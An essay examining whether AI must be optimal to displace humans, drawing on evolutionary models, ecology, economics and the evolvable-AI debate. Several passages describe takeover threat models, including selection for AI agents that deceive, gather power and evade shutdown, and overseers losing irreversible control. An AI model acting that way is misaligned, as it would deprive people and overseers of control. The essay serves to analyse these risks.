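# Must an AI be optimal to outcompete humans? Decentralised self-improvement, adaptation and communication delay

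## The two questions and the terms they need

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. One of its concerns is displacement, the possibility that machines will come to do what humans do, but better or more cheaply, until humans lose their work, their influence over events or the means of staying alive. The English novelist Samuel Butler raised this worry as early as 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, when he predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". The philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote him in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper sceptical of the idea that evolution will turn AI against humans.

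Believers and sceptics disagree on two questions. The optimality question is whether an AI must be optimal, or nearly so, to displace humans, or only needs to outperform them. Optimal means achieving the best performance attainable on a stated task under stated limits of physics, computation and information. The adaptation question is whether an AI made of many parts, each able to vary, copy and improve itself, would cope with new conditions better than humans, and how much the delay in sending messages between the parts would hold it back.

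*Why entropy means you might not have to worry as much*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is an example of a "yes" answer to the optimality question. According to the post, no AI, however powerful, can simulate an open system faster than the system itself runs. It therefore has to predict by rules of thumb, and its errors accumulate until its forecasts turn into noise. A rival with far less computing power can then win by luck or closer observation. These premises are reasonable for chaotic systems like the weather, but they don't justify the post's reassuring conclusion, because human forecasts decay too. A general who can see three days ahead has a large advantage over one who can see only one day ahead, even if neither can see the end of the war.

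The two questions can have different answers. Suppose an insurer pays people five dollars a letter to answer its customers, and they get 95 letters in 100 right. A program that nobody ever updates gets 90 right at five cents a letter. It is less accurate than the staff, well short of the optimum of 100, and unable to adapt. The insurer will still give it the work as long as an extra mistake costs less than $99, which is the saving of $4.95 a letter divided by the extra error rate of 0.05. Now suppose a different program rewrites itself every night, tries a thousand variants and masters any new kind of letter within a day. It adapts faster than any human staff could, but it threatens nobody because it runs on one computer with no network connection and the staff can switch it off.

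Real cases are harder to classify than the insurer's. In a comment thread on his newsletter, Boudry cites computer viruses as a natural experiment, saying that they have been loose and mutating since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and have not come close to taking over the internet. But Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as things that reproduce without any source of mutation. If so, most viruses are not examples of a contained adapter, and their containment is weak evidence about software that does adapt. By contrast, *Robot Evolution* (2021), a paper on the ethics of robots that evolve, argues that such robots could do significant harm with animal-level intelligence because of their bodies, numbers and cooperation, as with ants and wasps. Nobody has built such robots yet, but they would be dangerous competitors that are nowhere near optimal.

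### Performance, fitness and improvement

Relative advantage is how much better one competitor does than another, however far either is from the optimum. The insurer's program had a relative advantage in cost but a disadvantage in accuracy, and cost mattered more.

Fitness is the rate at which a type of thing persists and multiplies in a given environment. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses the word in nearly the same way, for the degree to which an AI system propagates. The definition has to include the environment because, in a remark quoted by *Self-Concern Across Scales*, a paper on AI and biology, fitness "only has meaning in the context of a concrete set of constraints". Fitness also differs from quality. In Hendrycks's history of web browsers, Microsoft's monopoly helped Internet Explorer persist for years, because some websites required it and users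 could not remove it. It lost its place once the web had changed and it no longer worked properly with many sites. He also notes that an AI product can spread by being useful or merely appearing useful.

Adaptation is a change in behaviour or make-up that restores or raises performance after conditions change. Self-improvement is an AI system's contribution to making itself or its successors more capable. Either can occur without the other. A chess program that tunes its own search improves itself without adapting, because the rules of chess haven't changed. A model that works out how to fill in an unfamiliar tax form has adapted, though it may be no more capable afterwards.

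*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay that approaches AI from genetics, distinguishes replication from recursive self-improvement (improvement that feeds further improvement). It argues that computers cannot evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate without any human help while getting steadily better at it. This is a reasonable condition for machines that evolve on their own, but it does not protect the insurer's staff, because the insurer will copy the AI.

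### Three senses of "decentralised"

A decentralised AI has no single point of decision. In practice writers use the adjective for three arrangements that need not occur together.

The hardware may be in many places. A company can run identical copies of one model in twenty data centres on four continents, while one team decides the design of every copy and can replace them all.

Many agents (AI systems that take actions as well as producing text) may each make their own decisions. Each agent acts on what it can see locally, as ants do, without waiting for instructions from a centre. A thousand such agents could share one machine.

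Selection may instead act on many variants separately, so that each spreads or disappears according to its own results. This happens when thousands of developers modify a freely downloadable model and users adopt some versions and ignore others. It also happens inside a single building when an operator runs an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that repeatedly copies and alters the best of a batch of candidate programs. In that case, one operator still decides how the variants are scored.

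Communication delay affects these arrangements differently. Latency is the time a signal takes to arrive, and bandwidth is the amount of information a channel carries per unit of time. A lorry full of hard disks has high bandwidth but a latency of hours, while a telegraph wire has low bandwidth and low latency. High latency slows any decision that distant sites must reach together. It has little effect on variants that succeed or fail independently, though it can slow the spread of a good idea between them.

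The usual opposite of a decentralised AI is a singleton, a single decision-making agency with no rival able to challenge it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and his *What is a Singleton?* (2005) says the agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would qualify if no independent space colony or alien civilisation lay within reach, and so might a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, and a machine singleton might run evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity. A singleton could therefore distribute its hardware, most of its decisions and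 even its evolutionary selection, and centralise only the topmost decisions. Much of the argument over whether a centralised or a decentralised AI would be the stronger competitor overlooks this overlap between the two.

### What natural selection requires

The claim that AI systems could evolve rests on three conditions set out by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In his 1980 version, reproduced in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007), members of a species vary, the variation is partly heritable, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. These conditions do not refer to DNA. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists what a regulator would look for in software, and the list closely matches the three conditions.

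| Condition | In living things | In software |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Members of a species differ in body and behaviour | Systems differ after someone, or the system itself, rewrites a prompt, retrains a model, merges two models or builds a new tool |
| Heredity | Offspring resemble their parents | A new version keeps the prompts, memories, code or adapters (small add-ons to a trained model) of an old one |
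| Differential reproduction | Some variants leave more offspring | Some versions multiply more than others because of benchmark scores, sales, user engagement or skill at evading shutdown |

Rana and Singh list the ability to create new instances separately and add access to the outside world through browsers, cloud accounts or robots. Without that access, a population of programs can still evolve, but only within its isolated computing environment.

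Writers disagree about how strictly to read the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* includes reproduction among them. Hendrycks replaces heredity with "retention", which requires only that each iteration resemble the one before. On his reading, even a model that a company trains from scratch retains something, because the company reuses its architectures and datasets. A simulation in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) gives the looser reading some support, because its units sustain a Darwinian process by altering their surroundings, without ever reproducing. But meeting looser conditions means less. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's criteria, but they call those criteria minimal because a process can meet them and still be only marginally Darwinian.

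A formula makes their point easier to see. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is an individual's value for the trait, $w$ is the number of descendants it leaves, $\bar w$ is the average of $w$, and $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between an individual and its descendants. Take ten AI agents, five of which ask a human before they spend money ($z=1$) and five of which do not ($z=0$). Users find the asking tiresome, so they make one copy of each agent that asks and two of each agent that does not, then retire the originals. The next generation has five that ask and ten that do not, so the share that ask falls from a half to a third. In the equation, the covariance is −0.25 and the average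 number of copies is 1.5, so the first term is −1/6. The copies are exact, so the second term is zero.

If the developer now patches every copy so that it asks, the second term becomes +2/3, the total change is +1/2, and every agent in the new generation asks. The patch more than offsets the selection against asking. It also suspends heredity for this trait, because the copies of both kinds of agent now behave alike. Humans can also change the first term by choosing which agents to copy. All three of Lewontin's conditions then still hold, and the population moves towards or away from asking as the humans prefer. Whether selection makes AI dangerous therefore depends on who controls the copying and editing, and on whether they keep that control.

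### Who has argued what

The best-known argument for danger concerns a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky are the most prominent proponents of this argument. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) describes the scenario as an autonomous agent modifying itself until it is superintelligent, then destroying humanity in "supremely effective pursuit of poorly specified goals". Benthall rejects this scenario because it requires the agent to improve its own predictions rapidly by self-modification, which he argues has important limits. If he is right, he has answered one route to danger, but an AI that got ahead of humans slowly, or with plenty of help from its developers, would not depend on rapid self-modification.

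Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues from competition instead. Companies and armies adopt whichever AI agents serve them best, and he expects the most successful agents to be those that deceive, gather power and take their constraints lightly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, concludes that AIs "will simply be more fit than humans".

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen go further with substrate-needs convergence, the claim that self-sustaining machinery is subject, over time, to selection for effects that serve its own physical needs and are lethal to humans. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts, explains the theory to readers used to thinking about alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, written with Ellen's help, summarises the argument without endorsing it.

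In 2026 the dispute reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of "evolvable AI". These are systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, separates breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment and human control weakens. Boudry and Friederich had already compared AI development to domestication, in which humans select for docility.

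The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers imply. Boudry and Friederich grant that superintelligent AIs which "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry acknowledge this agreement in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) and say the dispute is over how near we are to that situation. The two camps hardly differ on the optimality question. Boudry agrees with his opponents in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the debate dwells too much on human-level intelligence, and quotes their view that evolvable AI might pose risks "long before" it reached that level.

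### What it means to outcompete humans

In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans". Replacing humans and dominating them are different outcomes, and a machine would need different advantages for each.

An AI needs an advantage on particular tasks at a particular price to take a job. The insurer's program had that advantage. It did not have to copy itself or work well outside the office, because the employer chose it. The people it displaced kept their property, their legal rights and their votes.

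Control requires a broader advantage. In Hendrycks's sketch of how humans might lose control, overseers check an AI's work carefully at first, then stop after months or years without a correction. Managers then give it open-ended goals, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms and countries that hold back lose ground to those that don't. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that AIs could expand their influence "in ways that we can't reverse". For that to happen, an AI has to make decisions well enough, across enough of the economy, that no single firm or government will accept the losses from returning those decisions to humans. Each might still be able to switch off its own systems but decline to go first.

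Depriving humans of the resources they need to live, such as land, energy, water and breathable air, would require the most of the machines. They would have to run, repair and supply themselves without human labour, and defend what they took against people who would have every reason to fight back. *Substrate Needs Convergence* therefore limits its claim to AI systems comprehensive enough to form a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem. Even so, the machines would only need to be self-sufficient and have a large enough advantage over humans, which may still leave them far from optimal. Boudry and Friederich cite what the computer scientist Stuart Russell named the gorilla problem: the survival of gorillas now depends entirely on humans, one of their close relatives. Humans reached that position with a brain that the same paper describes as severely limited in computing power, speed and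 memory.

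## Why a competitor needs only to be better, and by how much

Humans gained power over gorillas even though human brains were nowhere near the best possible. Population genetics, the mathematics of how types of organism become more or less common, helps explain why they didn't need to be. Its equations compare competitors with each other and contain no term for the optimum.

### How a small advantage compounds

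Imagine a population of two types, A and B, whose members all reproduce once a generation. A makes up a share $p$ of the population, and each A leaves $w$ times as many offspring as each B. In the next generation A's share is

$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + (1-p)}$$

Dividing A's new share by B's new share gives the new odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds therefore grow by a factor of $w$ every generation. Suppose $w$ is 1.1, so that A leaves eleven offspring for every ten of B's, and A starts at 0.1% of the population. To reach 99.9%, its odds have to rise from 1/999 to 999, which is a factor of 998,001. That takes

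$$t = \frac{\ln 998{,}001}{\ln 1.1} \approx 145 \text{ generations}$$

A takes over in less than three years if a generation lasts one week, and in about 3,600 years if it lasts 25 years, roughly the human figure. The takeover lasts about 1,390 generations if A's advantage is only 1%, and 20 if A leaves twice as many offspring as B. These figures would be the same even if a third type, which has never arisen, could leave ten times as many offspring as B.

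Microbiologists use the same arithmetic in the laboratory. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recommend tracking the logarithm of the odds in most cases, because it rises in a straight line under a constant advantage. The slope of that line is the selection coefficient, the standard measure of how strongly selection favours a type. They also distinguish relative fitness, which predicts how the mix of two types will change, from absolute fitness, which predicts whether a type's numbers will grow or shrink, so a type can lose share for a long time while its numbers grow.

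The equation can't be applied directly to humans and AI systems, because they are not two types in one population. They have no common generation length, and AI systems can multiply much faster than people. Counting individuals doesn't help either, since a company might run ten thousand copies of a model at noon and fifty at midnight. It makes more sense to compare the resources each side controls, such as electricity, land or money, and to measure growth per year.

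Suppose AI systems use 1% of the world's electricity and their use grows by 30% a year, while all other use grows by 3%. The ratio of AI use to other use then rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03 each year, and AI reaches half of the total in about 20 years. Over the same period, the other users' share falls from 99% to half, but their consumption grows by nearly 80%, so they are better off than before. This assumes that the supply can keep growing that fast.

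The choice of time unit matters even for bacteria and yeast. Fink and Manhart simulated contests between mutant yeasts and the original strain, and found that the ranking of some mutants depended on whether their advantage was measured per generation or per feeding cycle. A claim that AI is "10% fitter" than humans would mean very little without a unit of time.

A small advantage also leaves humans more time to respond. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival, points out that the relevant rival is a human with the latest tools. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 who had an image generator. If the gap is small, she argues, humans lose control more slowly, and governments might offset the pressure by subsidising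 human involvement. For example, a 10% advantage disappears if a subsidy raises the humans' growth by 10%. But the subsidy has to last as long as the advantage and grow if the advantage grows.

### How much overlap there is between their needs

Shares stop being harmless when resources run short. Ecologists describe that situation with the Lotka–Volterra competition equations:

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1 N_1\left(1 - \frac{N_1 + \alpha_{12}N_2}{K_1}\right)$$

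$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2 N_2\left(1 - \frac{N_2 + \alpha_{21}N_1}{K_2}\right)$$

$N_1$ and $N_2$ are the population sizes of the two competitors, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their growth rates with unlimited room. $K_1$ and $K_2$ are their carrying capacities, the numbers the environment would support if each competitor had it to itself. The coefficient $\alpha_{21}$ measures how much an extra member of competitor 1 holds back competitor 2, compared with an extra member of competitor 2. It is 1 if both need exactly the same things and 0 if competitor 1 has no effect on competitor 2.

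Suppose competitor 1 has filled the environment and a few members of competitor 2 arrive. They can multiply only if $K_2 > \alpha_{21}K_1$. Likewise, competitor 1 can invade an environment full of competitor 2 only if $K_1 > \alpha_{12}K_2$. If both can invade, they coexist. If only one can, it eliminates the other, which ecologists call competitive exclusion. If neither can, the outcome depends on which has the head start.

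Take $K_1 = 105$ and $K_2 = 100$, a 5% advantage. If both coefficients are 1, competitor 2 would need $100 > 105$ to come back from low numbers, so it dies out. If both are 0.8, it needs only $100 > 84$, and it survives. The two then settle at

$$N_1 = \frac{105 - 0.8 \times 100}{1 - 0.8^2} \approx 69, \qquad N_2 = \frac{100 - 0.8 \times 105}{1 - 0.8^2} \approx 44$$

Competitor 1 would need a carrying capacity above 125 to eliminate its rival. The advantage required for exclusion grows quickly as the overlap shrinks:

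| Both coefficients | Numbers if $K_1 = 105$ and $K_2 = 100$ | $K_1$ needed to eliminate competitor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 and 0 | above 100 |
| 0.95 | 103 and 3 | above 105.3 |
| 0.8 | 69 and 44 | above 125 |
| 0.5 | 73 and 63 | above 200 |
| 0.2 | 89 and 82 | above 500 |

A competitor can survive and still lose most of its population. With an overlap of 0.95, competitor 2 coexists with its rival, but its population is 97% smaller than it would be alone. Exclusion depends on the ratio of the two carrying capacities, not on how close either is to the optimum, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change the conditions for it.

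A competitor may even win with the lower carrying capacity if it does more harm than it suffers. Let $K_1 = 60$ and $K_2 = 100$, and suppose that each member of competitor 1 poisons enough ground for two members of competitor 2 ($\alpha_{21} = 2$), while each member of competitor 2 removes room for only half a member of competitor 1 ($\alpha_{12} = 0.5$). Competitor 1 can invade because $K_1$ is more than $0.5 \times 100 = 50$, and competitor 2 then can't return because $K_2$ is less than $2 \times 60 = 120$. The environment ends up with 60 members of competitor 1, although it could have held 100 members of competitor 2.

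Nobody has measured these coefficients for humans and machines, and the equations leave out laws, strikes and off switches. They do help answer Grace's objection that animals of every level of intelligence exist side by side, and that elephants have not in any sense won over gnats. The equations predict such coexistence when two species share almost no limiting resources. An AI economy would have no use for bread, but it would need the land, energy and water that people use to make bread. Its overlap with humans could also grow, for instance if solar panels for data centres replaced wheat fields.

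Grace makes a stronger argument when she says that intelligence is only one advantage among many. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also help to win resources, and AI systems may lack all of them. An AI could be more intelligent than any human and still have a low carrying capacity because nobody would let it sign a contract. To outcompete humans, it needs an overall advantage at obtaining and using resources, which requires more than being cleverer but far less than being optimal.

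### Why the better competitor can lose by chance

A rare type can die out by chance even if it is superior, which the calculations so far have ignored. A single superior bacterium may die before it divides, just as a superior product may fail because its only two customers go bankrupt. Population geneticists study this with the Moran process, a model in which one individual reproduces and one dies at every step, so the population always has $N$ members. At each step, a newcomer with relative reproductive rate $r$ is $r$ times as likely to reproduce as any given resident.

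Whenever the number of newcomers changes, it is then $r$ times as likely to go up as to go down. It follows that each additional copy raises the chance of an eventual takeover by $1/r$ times as much as the copy before it did. The $N$ increases form a geometric series that has to add up to 1, and its first term is the chance that a single newcomer will take over, known as the fixation probability:

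$$\rho = \frac{1 - 1/r}{1 - 1/r^N}$$

For $r = 1.1$ and $N = 100$, this probability is about 9%, so a newcomer that is 10% better than everyone else disappears ten times out of eleven. For $r = 0.9$ and the same population size, it is about three in a million. *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* notes that an inferior newcomer's chances fall exponentially as the population grows, whereas a beneficial mutant in a large population keeps a chance of about $1 - 1/r$.

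The 9% applies to a single copy. Ten copies have a 61% chance of taking over, and thirty have a 94% chance. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* explains that chance can eliminate a beneficial type while it is rare, but once it is common, a model without randomness predicts its spread well. Chance therefore offers humans little lasting protection from AI. A developer can launch ten thousand copies of a product, and if it fails, another developer can try next month.

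A newcomer's chance of taking over also depends on how unevenly success is distributed. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a rule of thumb for a newcomer with a small advantage $s$ in a large population. Its chance is roughly $2s/\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ is the variance in the number of offspring. Even a slight advantage therefore has a fair chance when most individuals leave similar numbers of offspring, but it matters much less when a few leave thousands and the rest leave none. Software markets probably resemble the second case, since a few hits collect most of the users.

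*An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* (Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested how far advantage outweighs luck. The researchers mixed about 300 wild strains of yeast and let them compete for up to 720 generations in six media, with 20 replicates of each. Every strain that still made up at least 1% of some replicate at the end came from the top 5% in initial fitness for that medium. In three of the media, the same strain won all 20 times. In the others, three to five strains remained at the end, in proportions that varied between replicates, and the researchers suspect that chance mutations caused much of this variation. One strain apparently acquired a very helpful mutation after it had fallen below one cell in a thousand. So a large advantage determined which strains remained common, and luck mattered more among those that were nearly equal.

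### Why the fastest replicator can lose

Luck aside, the type that does best under ideal conditions can lose consistently. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), by Claus Wilke and colleagues, demonstrated this with small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and evolve. The team evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the low mutation rate copied itself markedly faster than the one that came to dominate at the high rate. The fast and slow programs then competed against each other at a range of mutation rates. According to *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, a later paper on the experiment, the slower program always won once the mutation rate was high enough.

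This happens because mutations tend to harm the fast program more than the slow one. An account by Caltech, where Wilke worked, compares the fast program to a high, narrow peak, where most steps lead sharply downhill, and the slow one to a lower, broader peak, where a step in any direction makes little difference. The researchers called the result "survival of the flattest".

A simplified example shows how the error rate can determine which of two programs wins. A fast program makes three copies in the time that a slow one makes two. Of the copies that contain an error, 90% of the fast program's fail, but only 30% of the slow program's do. If one copy in ten contains an error, the fast program averages 2.73 working copies to the slow one's 1.94 and wins. If six in ten do, it averages 1.38 to the slow one's 1.64 and loses. The two are equal when just under half of the copies contain an error.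 *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* calls this kind of threshold a critical mutation rate.

Strictly speaking, the fittest type still wins. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* objects to treating "flattest" and "fittest" as opposites, because resistance to mutation is a component of fitness. This is correct, because fitness depends on the environment, which includes the mutation rate. The experiment shows that fitness can't be judged by top replication speed alone.

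*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports signs of the same effect in neural networks that copy themselves. As the networks evolved, a smaller share of mutations was lethal and a larger share was neutral or only slightly harmful. This evidence is less direct than a race between a fast type and a robust one. The experiment also had a high mutation rate, whereas computers ordinarily copy files exactly, so the lesson for AI applies mainly where people or programs keep modifying the copies. There, a model with the best benchmark score could lose to a mediocre one that still works after many users have carelessly retrained it.

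### Sixty thousand generations in a flask

In 1988 Richard Lenski, later a co-author of the digital experiment, started the longest-running test of whether winners approach an optimum. It follows twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* in flasks where glucose limits their growth. Every day the researchers move a hundredth of each culture to fresh medium, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations as they grow back. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later revive to compete against its descendants.

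For Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, the question was whether the bacteria were running out of ways to improve. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples of nine populations, taken after 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. Two curves had fitted the data from the first 50,000 generations:

$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$$

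Here $w$ is fitness relative to the original ancestor and $t$ is the number of generations. The hyperbolic curve on the left levels off at 1.70, while the power law on the right keeps rising, though more and more slowly. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbolic curve predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. The bacteria gained 5.1%, and all nine populations were still improving.

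*What is adaptation by natural selection?* gives two reasons for the slowdown. Lineages with different helpful mutations compete with each other, so many of those mutations are lost, and a given mutation helps a fit bacterium less than an unfit one. If the power law holds, the bacteria will reach twice the ancestor's fitness after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers. No experiment of this length can prove that fitness has no ceiling, and a flask with a fixed supply of sugar presumably has one. But when Lenski's group extended the power law millions of generations into the future, the growth rates it implied were still within the range that some bacteria achieve in ideal conditions. At every stage, the winners displaced their predecessors even though they still had plenty of room to improve.

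Fink and Manhart reanalysed competition data from the experiment and confirmed the long-term trend on both of their clocks, although the ranking of the twelve populations differed between the two clocks at almost every point in time. *The stagnation paradox* points out, however, that a strain can beat its ancestor in a shared flask without growing better alone. The evolved bacteria yield fewer cells than the ancestor when the two grow separately. Successive AI products could likewise take customers from one another for years without serving them any better.

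Fierce competition can even stop the winners from reaching the optimum. *Studies On Slack*, an essay on evolution and economics, describes an imaginary planet of eyeless animals on which an eye needs three parts, each useless without the others and each adding 1% to the animal's food needs. Where the least fit always die, animals with one part die out and eyes never evolve. Eyes can evolve in isolated valleys, where chance plays a larger role. The Moran formula shows a similar effect of population size: a variant with a 1% handicap has a 0.6% chance of taking over a population of 100, but about one chance in 2.3 million in a population of 1,000. So a market full of struggling AI firms might settle on designs that are well short of the best but could still be good enough to displace human workers.

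### Whether trade would protect humans

Economists object to this line of argument because people trade with their competitors. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, bases the objection on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Trade depends on opportunity cost, which is what a producer gives up by doing one thing instead of another.

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or teach 20 lessons with an hour of computing, while a person can write one report or teach one lesson in an hour. The AI is far better at both, but its owner gives up five reports for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only one. If they trade three reports for each lesson, the person gets three reports for an hour of teaching instead of writing one, and the owner gets a lesson for three reports instead of five. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that this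 logic will keep humans in work because AI is limited by computing power and humans by time. For the same reason, the "exclusion" in the Lotka–Volterra equations need not happen between trading partners, who can each gain from the other's presence.

The example does not show whether three reports would earn enough to buy dinner. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* notes that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while wages and the number of jobs collapse. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which still work in entertainment but are far fewer than before the car. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something, but their work no longer covered the cost of their keep.

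In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that Europeans who reached the Americas could have grown richer by trading peacefully with the inhabitants and leaving them their land, but the land could be worth more to them than the trade. He expects the same problem with sunlight, which a superintelligence could probably turn into more of what it values than humans could. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* defends this reading of Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. The principle compares trading with a partner to leaving that partner alone, and does not cover a rival who would rather take the partner's resources.

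Suppose a tutor teaches 1,000 lessons a year and needs $15,000 for food, housing and energy. If the computing for an equally good AI lesson costs $40, a school will pay her up to $40,000 a year, which is enough to cover her needs. If the cost falls to $10, the school will pay her at most $10,000. She may still have a comparative advantage in teaching, but she won't earn enough from it to live on.

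Smith's argument works if computing power stays scarce and is too valuable elsewhere to use for lessons. The price of an AI lesson would then stay high, and so could the tutor's wage. But expensive computing gives investors a reason to build more data centres, which need land and energy. If they can build them, computing gets cheaper while the tutor's rent and electricity bill go up. The overlap condition therefore applies to prices as it did to coefficients, and she is safe only if computing stays scarce because of something she doesn't consume, such as chip-making machines or a legal limit on data centres.

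Smith claims only that good jobs for everyone are possible, however capable AI becomes. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he complained that readers had taken this as a prediction. One of his critics, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, accepts comparative advantage as a model but argues that its simplifying assumptions break down far from the conditions economists built it for. The disagreement is therefore about future prices, which the principle cannot determine.

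Recent models illustrate both sides of the dispute. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) introduces AI that matches average human competence and coordination into a simulated economy of fourteen workers. All fourteen keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90 units, and coordinators' wages fall 46%, from 2.41 to 1.30. According to the paper, humans can remain worth hiring beside a more capable AI as long as their wages cover their outside option, which is what they could get without the job. If the outside option is starvation, wages must cover the cost of survival, which is $15,000 in the tutor example.

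*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic about how long the condition will hold. It describes human comparative advantage as retreating into two shrinking areas: physical work with easily measured results, and whatever nobody can measure. People would also keep some value by checking AI output, because an unchecked mistake can create legal liability, but the paper calls their remaining advantage "strictly provisional".

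Humans can own property, which gives them a protection that horses lacked. A tutor who earns too little to live on can still eat if she owns shares in the data centre or receives a state pension. Her income then depends on courts and governments enforcing her claim, even when someone else could use the same land and electricity more profitably.

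## How far below the best possible human performance lies

An AI can outperform humans at a task without being optimal, but only if the best human performance is below optimal. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the optimal one. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful ten-year-old can force a draw against anybody. On tasks with no headroom, a machine can undercut humans on price but can't outperform them.

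Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry on AI, grades machines in each domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. It calls a machine superintelligent if it is strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, or optimal in those where strongly superhuman performance is impossible, such as noughts and crosses. Some sceptics doubt that such a machine could exist, and argue that the limits which rule it out will protect humans. That conclusion follows only if humans are already near those limits.

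### Theorems about the average problem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which sceptics often cite. They concern algorithms that look for a good solution by trying one candidate after another and noting how each one scores. Let $f$ be the function that gives every candidate its score, and let $d_m$ be the list of scores an algorithm has seen after trying $m$ different candidates. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

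$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

The sum gives every possible $f$ the same weight, and on that average no search does better than a random one.

The result depends heavily on the averaging, as an example with three closed boxes shows. Each box holds a coin or nothing. If all eight ways of filling them are equally likely, opening one box gives no information about the others, and every order of opening finds coins equally fast on average. But if coins always lie in two neighbouring boxes, a searcher who starts in the middle finds one at once, while a searcher who starts at an end does so only half the time. Real problems usually have patterns like this. Nearby towns have similar weather, and similar molecules tend to behave alike. The theorems give each world with such patterns the same weight as each of the far more numerous worlds without any.

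The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, concedes that the theorems depend on this assumption. He argues for a looser principle, that improving one ability weakens another. No animal could survive more heat than deep-sea vent bacteria, multiply faster than other bacteria and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. Likewise, he thinks no single mind could play perfect Go, tell funny stories, bluff at poker and factor enormous numbers.

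One of Hoel's readers replied that trade-offs haven't stopped humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs are unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and humans could be far below it. Some of Hoel's remarks suggest that they are. He notes that people would do badly on a general measure of intelligence because they are bad at most conceivable problems, such as spotting the two pixels of the same colour on a television screen. He also says that specialists outcompete generalists, and that AI is already replacing the generalists. If he is right, an employer could replace a person with twenty narrow programs, and nobody would need to build a universal mind. Hoel has since accepted that single systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects human-level general AI in his lifetime, but not godlike AI.

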